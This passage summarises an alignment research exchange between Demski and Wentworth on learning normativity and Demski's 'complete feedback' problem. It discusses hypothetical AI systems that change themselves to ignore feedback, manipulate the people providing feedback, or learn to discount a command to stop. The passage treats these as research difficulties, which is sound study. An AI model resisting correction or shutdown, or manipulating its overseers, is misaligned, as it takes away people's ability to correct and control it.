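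Demski replied that starting from this assumption hard-codes a particular model of communication, which the system could never move beyond. Treating the source code as a message might allow the system to revise the model, but Demski thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that a system could do it. A system that can override all its assumptions also has nothing to fall back on if it starts too far from what people intend.

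Demski has continued the work in a series of posts, *Pointing at Normativity*. In a later post on "complete feedback", Demski asks how to stop a system from changing itself to ignore feedback that it wrongly considers corrupt. Making the system value future feedback even when it considers that feedback corrupt would address this, but may give it a reason to manipulate the people who provide the feedback. The off switch raises the same difficulty, because a robot that can learn to discount a careless thumbs-up might also learn to discount a command to stop.
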